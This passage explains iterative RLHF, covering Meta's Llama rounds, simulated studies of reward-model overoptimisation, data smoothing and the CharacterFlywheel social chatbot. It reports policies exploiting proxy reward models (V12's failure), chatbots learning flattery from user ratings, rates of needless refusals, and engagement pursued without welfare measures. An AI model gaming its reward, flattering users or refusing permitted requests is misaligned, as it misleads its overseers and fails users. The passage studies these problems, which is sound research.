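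This process produced five successive policies, V1 to V5. Until V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, and after that it added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. In rejection sampling, the largest model generated several answers to each prompt and the best available reward model selected one. Meta then trained the policy to imitate the selected answers. With this method, all the answers come from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. PPO updates the policy after each small group of answers, so later answers come from an updated policy and training can change the policy more within a round.

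Although the model was improving overall, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. Meta had trained it only on selected answers from V2, and rejection sampling can teach only what the sampled model already writes at least occasionally. If V2 seldom rhymed well, V3 would have had few good rhymes to imitate, and a skill that declines a little in each round could eventually disappear. In later rounds, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which *Llama 2* reports fixed the problem and improved performance considerably.

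The paper gives no figures for the decline or the recovery. Meta noticed the weaker rhymes by reading outputs, so other skills may have declined unnoticed. The gap was in the answers that the policy imitated, while the reward model kept using human comparisons from every batch. Later simulations tested data mixing and restarts under controlled conditions.

Meta kept this approach for its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons and new examples to imitate. Annotators compared replies from two different models and sometimes edited the better one, in which case the edited reply ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. As the model improved, they wrote harder prompts aimed at its weak areas. The reward model again learned from all comparisons to date, but the policy learned only from the latest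 batches. It was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses comparisons without first turning them into scores. Presumably, old comparisons help a reward model recognise many kinds of bad replies, while a policy gains little from being steered away from replies it no longer gives.

### Human judgements beside AI judges and automatic checks

According to Lambert, whose account runs to 2026, companies still buy human comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Buyers refine the instructions during the first weeks and expect to throw away much of that data. They hope the comparisons will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a team whose next policy is late cannot simply postpone the labelling and may have to keep paying for judgements of a model it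 no longer trusts.

Many teams avoid this expense by using a model as the judge. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe for open-source projects, which can rarely afford continuous human feedback. They first train a preference model on existing public comparisons, then use it in place of people to judge each new policy's replies. Training still proceeds in rounds, and the data stay on-policy. But if nobody updates the preference model, its errors persist in every round, and a policy can learn to exploit them, as agents did with the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments.

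For some tasks, a program can judge the replies. In mathematics, it can mark a reply with the right answer as better than one with a wrong answer. It can also check whether a reply follows an instruction, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. These checks take almost no effort to repeat, and their standards do not drift. But each check covers only one requirement, so a bad poem can still pass, just as the delivery robot could satisfy its spill sensor.

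Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and calls the collection of human data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human comparisons and the methods used to collect them. He reports that professional workforces still produce human preference data for the most popular models, and that much of the other human effort now goes into writing prompts and very difficult tasks. Public evidence therefore shows that developers still collect human preferences in rounds, but not how much those preferences determine a current model's behaviour.

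In the weekly batches at both Anthropic and Meta, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the replies. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether people in this position favour replies that agree with them, and so teach the policy to flatter. Popular chatbots can now also collect preferences from their users, for example by showing two replies and asking which is better, and these users are likewise judging answers to their own questions.

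## Four simulated rounds and their effect on overoptimisation

Anthropic and Meta changed their models, labellers and amount of data between rounds, so we can't tell from their results which part of the procedure helped. Wolf and colleagues simulated the procedure with a program as the judge, which let them change one part at a time. They wanted to know whether repeated rounds eliminate overoptimisation, only delay it, or bring it back in a new form each time.

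### A reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality with people is expensive because small differences only show up over a large number of judgements. Wolf and colleagues therefore followed Gao and colleagues in using a large, fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of people, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model picks the better reply in each pair, a smaller reward model called the proxy learns from those choices, and the policy trains against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any reply at any time, researchers can plot true and measured reward together and see where they diverge.

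The proxy is deliberately much smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), who used the same arrangement for a single round in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the size difference simulates a real difficulty, because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model had 7 billion parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million.

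The policy was an open language model with 410 million parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate example answers, and the resulting model is the base policy. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions made for testing methods that learn from human feedback.

In each round, the policy from the previous round wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked one reply from each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy, always from the same initial network, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored replies to 2,000 unseen instructions, for a total of 160,000 scores per four-round run and 1.28 million across eight runs, which is about how many human comparisons Meta collected for all of Llama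 2.

The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a policy at a divergence of 200 lost just 0.02 points of reward. Almost nothing kept the policy from exploiting the proxy.

### Which judgements to train on

By the fourth round there are 4,000 judgements, and the researchers can train the proxy on all of them, on the newest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from the four rounds. The table compares these options with the first round. In every row, training started from the base policy and used only the newest proxy.

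| Proxy | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the replies | True reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Base policy | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4, newest only | 1,000 | Round 3 | Stays positive |
| Round 4, sample | 1,000 | Base policy and rounds 1 to 3 | Stays positive, slightly better than newest only |
| Round 4, all pooled | 4,000 | Base policy and rounds 1 to 3 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

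A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Replies could be up to 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For a reply of that length, 200 nats means the trained policy makes each token about 2.2 times as likely as the base policy did, on average.

The first two proxies learned from the same number of comparisons, so the amount of data can't explain why one led to a collapse and the other didn't. They differed in the replies that the judge compared. This is cleaner evidence for fresh judgements than Anthropic's experiment with mixed data, though Wolf and colleagues ran the newest-only setting with four seeds instead of eight.

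Pooling added a further gain, and most of it probably came from the amount of data, since the sample covered the same four policies with a quarter of the comparisons. The amount may have mattered more here than in a company's loop. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. That threshold may not carry over to other models and data, but if a similar one applied here, only the pooled proxies passed it. A company that collects 100,000 comparisons a round would be far above it from the first round.

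Theoretical work also usually assumes pooling. In the loop analysed in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every round adds one comparison and refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. Pooling takes more computing but doesn't add to the judge's workload. Over four rounds, it means training on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000.

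### Combining successive reward models

A team could also keep its old reward models and combine them with the new one. Write r₁ to r_k for the models from rounds 1 to k, and w₁ to w_k for their network weights. Besides using r_k alone, Wolf and colleagues tried three combinations:

average: r(x, y) = [r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y)] / k

minimum: r(x, y) = the lowest of r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)

averaged weights: w = (w₁ + … + w_k) / k.

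An invented example shows how the average and the minimum differ. Three reward models score a plain, correct reply at 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. A second reply exploits a mistake in the first model and gets 4.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The second reply has the higher average, 1.5 to 1.0, but the lower minimum, 0.2 to 0.8, because one inflated score doesn't raise the minimum.

Taking the minimum can also reject good replies, however. Suppose a third reply really is better than the plain one, but in a style the base policy never used. The model from round 1 gives it 0.1 and the later models give it 2.0 and 2.4. Its average is 1.5, but its minimum is 0.1, so a low score from the oldest and least informed model can block an improvement. The minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't provide. A model whose rewards were all 5 points higher would rarely give the lowest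 score.

With 70-million-parameter proxies, the combinations performed much like the newest model alone, and none matched pooling the judgements. With 160 million parameters, the average and the minimum improved the most and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Taking the average or the minimum requires running every old model throughout training, whereas averaging the models' weights produces a single network. Because the results were similar, Wolf and colleagues suggest choosing by how much computation each method needs.

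These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious combinations of reward models with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation in a single round without reducing performance. The reward models in the simulated rounds had learned from different policies' replies. The team needed a new model because one from round 1 is unreliable on round 4's replies, which may also be why including the old model helped so little.

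### Where the next policy starts

The policy for each round can start from the base policy, from the last policy, or from a point between the start and the end of the previous round:

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × end of round k−1.

The formula applies to the network's weights, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose every round moves the policy 10 units in the same direction and η is 0.5. The interpolated policy starts its four rounds at 0, 5, 10 and 15 and finishes at 25. A policy that always continues from where the previous round ended (η = 1) finishes at 40, and one that restarts from the base each round never gets beyond 10.

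Restarting was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did worst. They overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted, with proxies trained on the same kind of sample, improved every round. Interpolation also improved steadily on average, but it didn't match restarting within four rounds, and the runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues think it might match restarting after more rounds, especially with larger reward models.

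The result supports Physical Intelligence's decision to restart its robot policies every round, though the simulation covered only language models.

A bad first round can do lasting damage, even though the judge sees the bad replies in the next round and can mark them down. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety that long training causes, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to strengthen.

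The lack of variety probably makes the new comparisons less informative too. Suppose the first round taught the policy to open every reply with a long apology. Both replies in each new pair would then have the apology, so the new reward model would learn which apologetic reply is better but not whether to apologise. The older comparisons wouldn't help if the base policy never apologised. In the simulation, both replies always came from the same policy. Anthropic and Meta showed people replies from different versions of a model, which would produce some pairs in which only one reply had the apology.

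Restarting restores the base policy's variety, but not behaviour that the base policy almost never produces. As *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out, a loop that relies on the policy's own randomness may never try the best answer if the policy rarely gives it. At a rate of one in 100,000, for example, such an answer has only an 8 per cent chance of appearing among the 8,000 replies judged in four rounds. To address this, the loop in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* favours reward models under which a much better policy looks possible, so the next policy tries replies of uncertain value. Taking the minimum of several reward models discourages such replies. The optimistic approach is reasonable only if someone judges the results before they do harm.

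### The gain from each further round

With pooled judgements and restarts, the gap between measured and true reward narrowed every round, and the policy reached a higher true reward at the same distance from the base. The improvements got smaller, though, and most settings gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in every setting after the fourth.

Average scores can hide mistakes on the small number of replies that a policy learns to exploit. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. The two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from the base, in every round but fastest in the first. However, the test ignores which reply received which score, so a proxy that ranked the replies in reverse order could pass if its scores were spread symmetrically.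 In the final round, proxies trained on the newest judgements alone did consistently well on this test, although pooling produced better policies.

Gao and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that further rounds would bring diminishing returns. In their experiments with a single round of reinforcement learning, true reward followed the formula d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are constants. Suppose a team covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

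d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The gain over a single round is b × d × ln k. For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and d = 7.4, one round ends with a true reward of about 0, no better than at the start. Two rounds reach 5.1, three reach 8.1 and four reach 10.2, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

This formula describes continuing each round from the last round's policy, which was the worst option in the simulation. The two results are compatible because the rounds differ in length. Gao and colleagues divide a single course of training into short stages, whereas every round in the simulation lasted the full 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimise. A team that wants to continue from its last policy should therefore probably stop each round early. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping in this case, but they did not test shorter rounds. The formula also assumes that a and b stay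 the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues call a simplification.

More rounds also don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise, choosing high scores partly means choosing noise that happens to be high. When both are normally distributed and the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, only three-quarters of any measured gain is real. Switching to a new reward model with the same amount of noise doesn't change that share.

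In principle, the rounds could reach a stable point, where refitting the reward model after training leaves it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's replies. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in the rewards can make a quite different policy the best one. A fifth or tenth round is therefore not guaranteed to close the remaining gap.

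### Iterative data smoothing

Another approach is to make the reward model harder to exploit without collecting new judgements. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace part of the problem to comparisons that appear too rarely in the data. "Iterative" here refers to repeated passes (epochs) through the same comparisons, not to rounds of human review.

Their example has three possible replies. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, the reward model that best fits the data gives C an infinitely higher reward than A, and a policy trained against that model will always choose C.

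Standard training treats each recorded choice as certain. Zhu and colleagues let the labels change. A label starts at 1 if the first reply won and 0 if it lost, and after every epoch they update it:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × the model's current probability.

This β sets the speed of the update and is unrelated to the KL penalty. A single comparison in 1,001 hardly affects the model in one epoch, so the model's estimated probability that C beats A stays near the initial 0.5. With β = 0.7, the label for C's win drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, then to about 0.55 and 0.51, which is close to a tie. The model has learned from the other 1,000 comparisons that A usually beats B, and the labels for that pair still average about 73 per cent. The method thus discounts choices only when little data supports them.

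Zhu and colleagues tested this with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. With standard training, the reward models began to get worse on unseen comparisons after one or two epochs, and policies trained against them overoptimised within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the true reward kept rising. The proof covers only a simplified problem in which labels move slightly over the whole of training. β = 0.7 doesn't meet that condition, so the case for using the method with neural networks rests on the experiments.

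Wolf and colleagues trained every proxy for five epochs, on only 1,000 comparisons in the first round. If those proxies began to overfit as early as the ones Zhu and colleagues trained, long training on few comparisons may have caused some of the collapse in round 1. A single round with smoothing or fewer epochs might then have looked better.

However, smoothing could work against the purpose of a new round. When a policy finds a new exploit, the first comparisons that reveal it are rare, and smoothing pushes rare comparisons towards a tie. In the delivery robot example, a few judgements about the wet floor might have little effect among hundreds of ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues tested a single round, where this problem doesn't arise.

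### A judge that never changes its mind

The simulated judge never gets tired or changes its standards, so old judgements mean the same as new ones, which favours pooling them. If human standards drift, using only the newest judgements might work better than it did here. Experience with real users suggests that batches can differ a great deal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a social chatbot from Meta, reports that its reward models predicted only about 50 to 60 per cent of choices in later batches they hadn't been trained on.

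The gold model both supplies the judgements and measures the result, so if a policy learned to exploit the gold model's mistakes, the charts would show an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of the method, which can't detect a mismatch between the labels and what people intended. They also warn that reward models may resemble each other. A proxy may then match a gold model more easily than it would match people's judgements, and the simulation would make the rounds look more effective than they are.

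The small models could bias the results in the other direction. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to less overoptimisation, so a 70-million-parameter proxy probably exaggerates it. The gap between measured and true reward was about the same for a larger policy as for a smaller one, but they tested only two policy sizes. They did not expect any of their policies to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise against extrapolating to systems that might be able to.

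A later experiment showed a fault that new rounds do not readily fix, even if the judge is consistent. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better replies also tended to contain a bias, such as promoting a brand. A judge who picks the better replies therefore tends to pick biased ones, and the reward model learns to reward both quality and bias. The researchers tried several remedies, including repeated rounds, but none solved the problem without making the replies worse. They deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, so the experiment does not show how often such a link arises in ordinary training.

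## Fifteen generations of Meta's social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel*, by Yixin Nie and colleagues at Meta, describes 15 versions (V1 to V15) of a chatbot that plays AI characters people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A company whose chatbot talks to real people has no gold model for judging whether a new version is better, so Meta released each version to some of its users and measured how much they used it. The team relied mainly on internal testing for the first seven versions. After the public launch on 29 July 2024, it released eight more, each 19 to 41 days after the last.

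The paper gives two end dates for this work, April 2025 and September 2025. April fits better with the release table, which ends with V15 on 25 March, and with the paper's description of 15 cycles in 15 months.

### From live conversations to a new version

Each generation starts with conversations between users and the current version. Automatic filters remove unsafe material and details that could identify someone. A program then groups similar prompts and discards near-duplicates. The team balances the rest so that no character supplies more than 3 per cent of the conversations and, because first impressions matter, at least 10 per cent are opening exchanges.

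Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then pick the more engaging of two replies. In one format they judge the last reply in a logged conversation, and in the other they chat with the character themselves and judge every turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions they mildly provoke a character to see whether it keeps to its instructions. If both replies fail, they write one that succeeds. The team drops pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model can't learn to score replies by those features alone.

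The team adds the new comparisons to the old ones and refits its reward models. It then trains the next policy, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The policy first learns to imitate selected replies, then gets a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, and finally goes through reinforcement learning against the reward model. Starting again from Llama resembles the restarts that worked best in the simulated rounds, and it means that one version's faults can reach the next only through the data and the reward models.

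During reinforcement learning, the policy writes only the next reply to a fixed conversation, so the reward never reflects how that reply affects later turns. The KL penalty is also looser than usual because its reference policy is a moving average of earlier checkpoints, which shifts as the policy changes. The penalty therefore slows the policy's changes without keeping the policy close to a fixed starting point.

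Candidate policies then go through offline tests, including standard benchmarks and automatic checks for faults such as needless refusals. The last step is a seven-day A/B test, in which the team randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the current one, usually 10 per cent of traffic each, and compares the two groups.

The comparison measures engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, including users who were never active. If the average rises from 2.0 days a week to 2.1, breadth rises by 5 per cent. Depth is the average amount of activity, apparently the number of messages sent, among users who were active at least once.

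Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 heavy users send 90 messages each and 50 light users send 10 each, for an average of 50. If a new version drives away ten of the light users, the average rises to about 54, although the total falls from 5,000 messages to 4,900. Breadth would also fall, so a team has to look at both measures.

### Signals for reward and signals for selection

Engagement was never part of the reward. Nie and colleagues say this is because engagement metrics are not differentiable, meaning no one can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter them. But reinforcement learning doesn't need a differentiable reward; agents have been trained on Atari scores, for example. A bigger obstacle is that no one can tell which replies affected a single figure covering a week of activity by thousands of users.

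The reward comes instead from the annotators' comparisons, which the team uses to fit two preference models. The pointwise model gives each reply a score through the Bradley–Terry formula, and this score guides reinforcement learning. The pairwise model takes both replies together and picks one. The team uses it only for testing, so the policy cannot directly exploit its mistakes.

The team also trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, giving a thumbs up, giving a thumbs down and writing feedback. It ended up using only the predictions for continuing and the thumbs up, and only to help select training data, not to reward replies. These predictions helped rank candidate replies in rejection sampling, which Meta had also used for Llama 2. The candidates came from several models, including larger ones that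 Meta never deployed, and the team dropped even the best candidate if its score was too low.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons for this restriction. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs ratings learns to favour flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions from the type of conversation without judging the reply. Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of V12, but they do not say whether its reward included any user signals.

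### The eight public versions

The table gives each public version's A/B results and reward-model win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the pointwise model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. The team calculated it separately for prompts from internal testers and from users. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

| Version | Released | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, internal prompts | Win rate, user prompts |
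|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 Aug 2024 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | 11 Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | 30 Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | 25 Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | 25 Nov 2024 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | 5 Jan 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | 14 Feb 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
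| V15 | 25 Mar 2025 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although the researchers report seven. V8 improved in depth but fell in breadth, and V12 did the reverse. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically clear gains on both measures. The largest gains, 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, came from different versions.

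New features account for some of the gains. V9 was the first public version that could create images on request. In an A/B test against a text-only baseline, image creation raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, as much as V9's whole lift. V10 began adding images unprompted, which the team calls the main driver of engagement in that version. Better replies may therefore have contributed little to breadth before V11.

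Multiplying the eight lifts gives growth of about 21 per cent in breadth and 74 per cent in depth, but only if every one-week gain lasted. The calculation also assumes that the team tested V13 against V12. If so, part of V13's 19.4 per cent made up for V12's loss. The paper's chart shows total engagement rising over the same months, but Nie and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to the models.

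The characters also became better at following their instructions. Internal users and specialists challenged them in conversation, and a language model judged whether their replies broke the character's description. Violations fell from 26.6 per cent for V2 to 5.8 per cent for V8. V7 had already reached 7.5 per cent before the public launch, so most of the improvement came from the annotators' tags and rewrites, and very little from public traffic. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell less, from about 27 per cent to 16 per cent by V15.

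### The failure of V12

The reward model had overestimated progress even before launch. When annotators compared each version from V2 to V7 with the one before, they preferred the new one in only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6 to 57.6 per cent. This did little harm as long as both figures were above 50.

V12 was the best version so far by the measure that training maximised. The reward model rated its replies to users' prompts as better 70.7 per cent of the time, and no earlier version had passed 66.5 per cent. But in the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9 per cent (confidence interval −5.6 to −0.2).

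The offline tests contained a warning. On prompts from internal testers, V12's win rate against its predecessor was only 43.7 per cent by the reward model's own scores. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the user traffic used to build the reward model, and that training had pushed it towards replies the reward model could not score reliably. The simulated rounds produced the same overoptimisation under controlled conditions. The pairwise model was little help in detecting this, as it preferred V12 on 66.8 per cent of users' prompts, probably because it was trained on the same kind of comparisons and shared some of the pointwise model's mistakes.

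The team also reports that emoji use rose sharply in V11 and V12, which made replies seem formulaic. It then changed the annotation guidelines and the training data, and says V13 to V15 used emoji more moderately. But the figures in the paper's appendix, which stop at V12, don't show a sharp rise. Emoji appeared in 15.9 per cent of V11's replies and 16.7 per cent of V12's, well below V1's 27.8 per cent. The team may be describing replies to a different set of prompts.

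After this failure, the team decided to keep win rates below 65 per cent, and ideally around 60. It also began to treat a wide gap between the internal and user win rates as a sign of overfitting. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 stayed within these limits, but V14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on users' prompts. V14 also achieved the largest breadth lift of all. V11 had exceeded 65 per cent too, and it raised depth by 18.2 per cent. A strict ceiling would have blocked two of the three most successful versions. (Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70 per cent, which V14 would have passed.)

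The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other public version. But with only one failure to learn from, the team can't determine where either limit should be.

### Reward models on later comparisons

Late in 2024 the team tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons. The team had trained each model on all the comparisons available at the time, so some of the batches were new to the earlier models. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that the model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50. The first figure is for logged conversations (static data) and the second is for live chats with annotators (interactive data).

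| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September model predicted 72.5 per cent of choices in its own static batch, but only 55.8 to 57.5 per cent in the three later ones. On interactive data, its accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to about chance, so a team that had kept training against it would have had almost no guidance on live conversations a month later.

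The October model, trained on an extra month of comparisons, matched the September model on the September batch and did far better on the October batch. But it did just as badly as the September model on the next two batches, so the extra data barely helped with November.

The November model did somewhat better, scoring 61.9 per cent on December's static data and 54.6 per cent on the interactive data. It may have benefited from the larger total, or December's comparisons may have been more like November's.

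The December model did well on all four batches because it had learned from all of them. Adding new comparisons did not make the models forget the old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping their annotation guidelines as constant as they could. If the annotators' standards had drifted far, old and new comparisons would have contradicted each other, and accuracy on the older batches would probably have dropped.

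The September model's accuracy dropped all at once and then stayed level, whereas a steady drift in the policy's behaviour or users' interests should have made it do worse on December's comparisons than on October's. Each batch may have had its own mixture of prompts and models. The figures along the diagonal of the table, where each model is tested on its own batch, may also be too high, because the paper does not say whether the team kept the test comparisons out of training. If the models had memorised those answers, the low figures for later batches would still be right.

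Disagreement between annotators also limits these scores. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged every pair. Training on their answers raised a pointwise model's accuracy in predicting a single annotator's choice from 59.0 to only 60.2 per cent at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8 to about 71 per cent. A test with one judgement per pair can therefore understate progress. But the September model's two scores on static data came from the same kind of annotation, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 72.5 to 57.2 per cent.

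These accuracies make V12's win rate look implausible. Suppose a reward model agrees with annotators on 72.5 per cent of pairs, and its mistakes favour the old and new versions equally often. Even if annotators preferred every reply from V12, it would report a win rate of only 72.5 per cent. For it to report V12's 70.7 per cent, annotators would have to prefer V12's replies about 96 per cent of the time. No version before launch had a win rate above 52.5 per cent against its predecessor. The calculation is rough, since a reward model makes fewer mistakes when one reply is clearly better. But it is much more likely that training had led V12 to produce replies that the reward model scored too highly, so the mistakes favoured V12.

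### Recent prompts against older ones

A new round updates the prompts as well as the judgements. To measure the effect of the prompts, the team continued reinforcement learning on two copies of the same policy, training one on conversations from the latest version's traffic and the other on conversations from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6 per cent more engagement depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

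Both copies wrote their own replies during training, so the difference came from the conversations they were replying to. These conversations include the chatbot's earlier turns, so a policy trained on old prompts learns to continue conversations that a different model began, which it rarely has to do once deployed. Users' topics may also have changed between versions, and the test does not separate these two explanations. The paper gives neither confidence intervals for this result nor the age of the older prompts.

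Recent prompts can also carry a fault from one version to the next. In another experiment, the team removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so the policy could not earn reward for the emoji themselves. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 within 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns. The reward model might also have given higher scores to an excitable tone that tends to come with emoji. The team now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward model's inputs.

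The choice of prompts can distort training in other ways. Developers often pick the prompts on which the policy gets the lowest average reward, assuming these are the hardest. Here the reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so this rule selected four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. The team now prefers prompts where the scores of several replies vary widely, since that suggests the policy gets them right only some of the time.

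### The claim of self-correction

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting, meaning that when one version gets worse in some respect, the next few put it right. Some of their figures fit this description. The share of replies that were long blocks of unformatted text jumped from 1.3 per cent in V12 to 6.8 per cent in V13, then fell to 0.9 per cent in V14. Needless refusals of users' requests fell from 48.8 per cent in V9 to 14.9 per cent in V14, although they rose again to 20.4 per cent in V15. (The main text describes a fall from over 20 per cent to under 5, which doesn't match these figures from the appendix.)

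Needless refusals on internal prompts rose from 17.0 per cent in V4 to 29.0 per cent in V5, released in June 2024. They did not return to the V4 level until V10, at the end of September.

Other changes never reversed. Only 3.9 per cent of V2's replies contained a list, compared with 13.2 per cent for both V14 and V15. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, Llama 3.1 had scored 86.0 per cent. The chatbot's score fell from 70.0 per cent for V8 to 55.8 per cent for V14, with only a partial recovery in V13. A social chatbot has little need to write programs, so the team may have had no reason to fix this. But the decline shows that a skill can keep getting worse while the main measures improve, as rhyming did for a time in Llama 2.

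Most of the faults that disappeared did so after engineers intervened. Some replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, and the team reduced this by 57.8 per cent by penalising long replies and changing the training formula. The chatbot also often answered Hindi speakers in English. The reward model gave higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts, so further rounds with the same kind of comparisons could have made the fault worse. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added examples in Hindi, and the failure rate dropped from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

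The team also has to think of measuring a fault before it can correct it. According to the appendix, V13 matched the user's language in only 58 per cent of Spanish conversations, compared with 98 per cent for V15. The appendix has no language figures for any version before V13, which came out more than five months after the launch. The evidence suggests that the team could usually repair a fault within a few versions once it had measured it and decided it mattered, which is a narrower claim than self-correction.

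### Engagement and users' welfare

Meta's stated goal for these models was engagement. Nie and colleagues mention well-being as one purpose of the characters, but they list no metric that measures it. A user who sends 19 per cent more messages may enjoy the conversations more or find it harder to stop.

The safeguards in the paper concern harmful content. Safety classifiers check characters when people create or change them, and they check users' prompts and the chatbot's replies during conversations. The system rejects a new character if it fails any required rule, and people review unclear cases. Before deployment, a new model must pass automatic tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These checks can block a dangerous reply, but they can't detect that someone is spending more time with a character than is good for them.

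Content checks had failed on Meta's chatbots before. According to Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025), the Wall Street Journal found that earlier versions would engage in sexual banter even with users who said they were teenagers. Meta said it had since added controls. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a revised version was ready.

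Age limits leave adults unprotected. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University argues that any lonely person may be vulnerable to a companion that has no needs of its own and that users can shape to suit themselves. He worries that policymakers will focus on protecting children and neglect adults.

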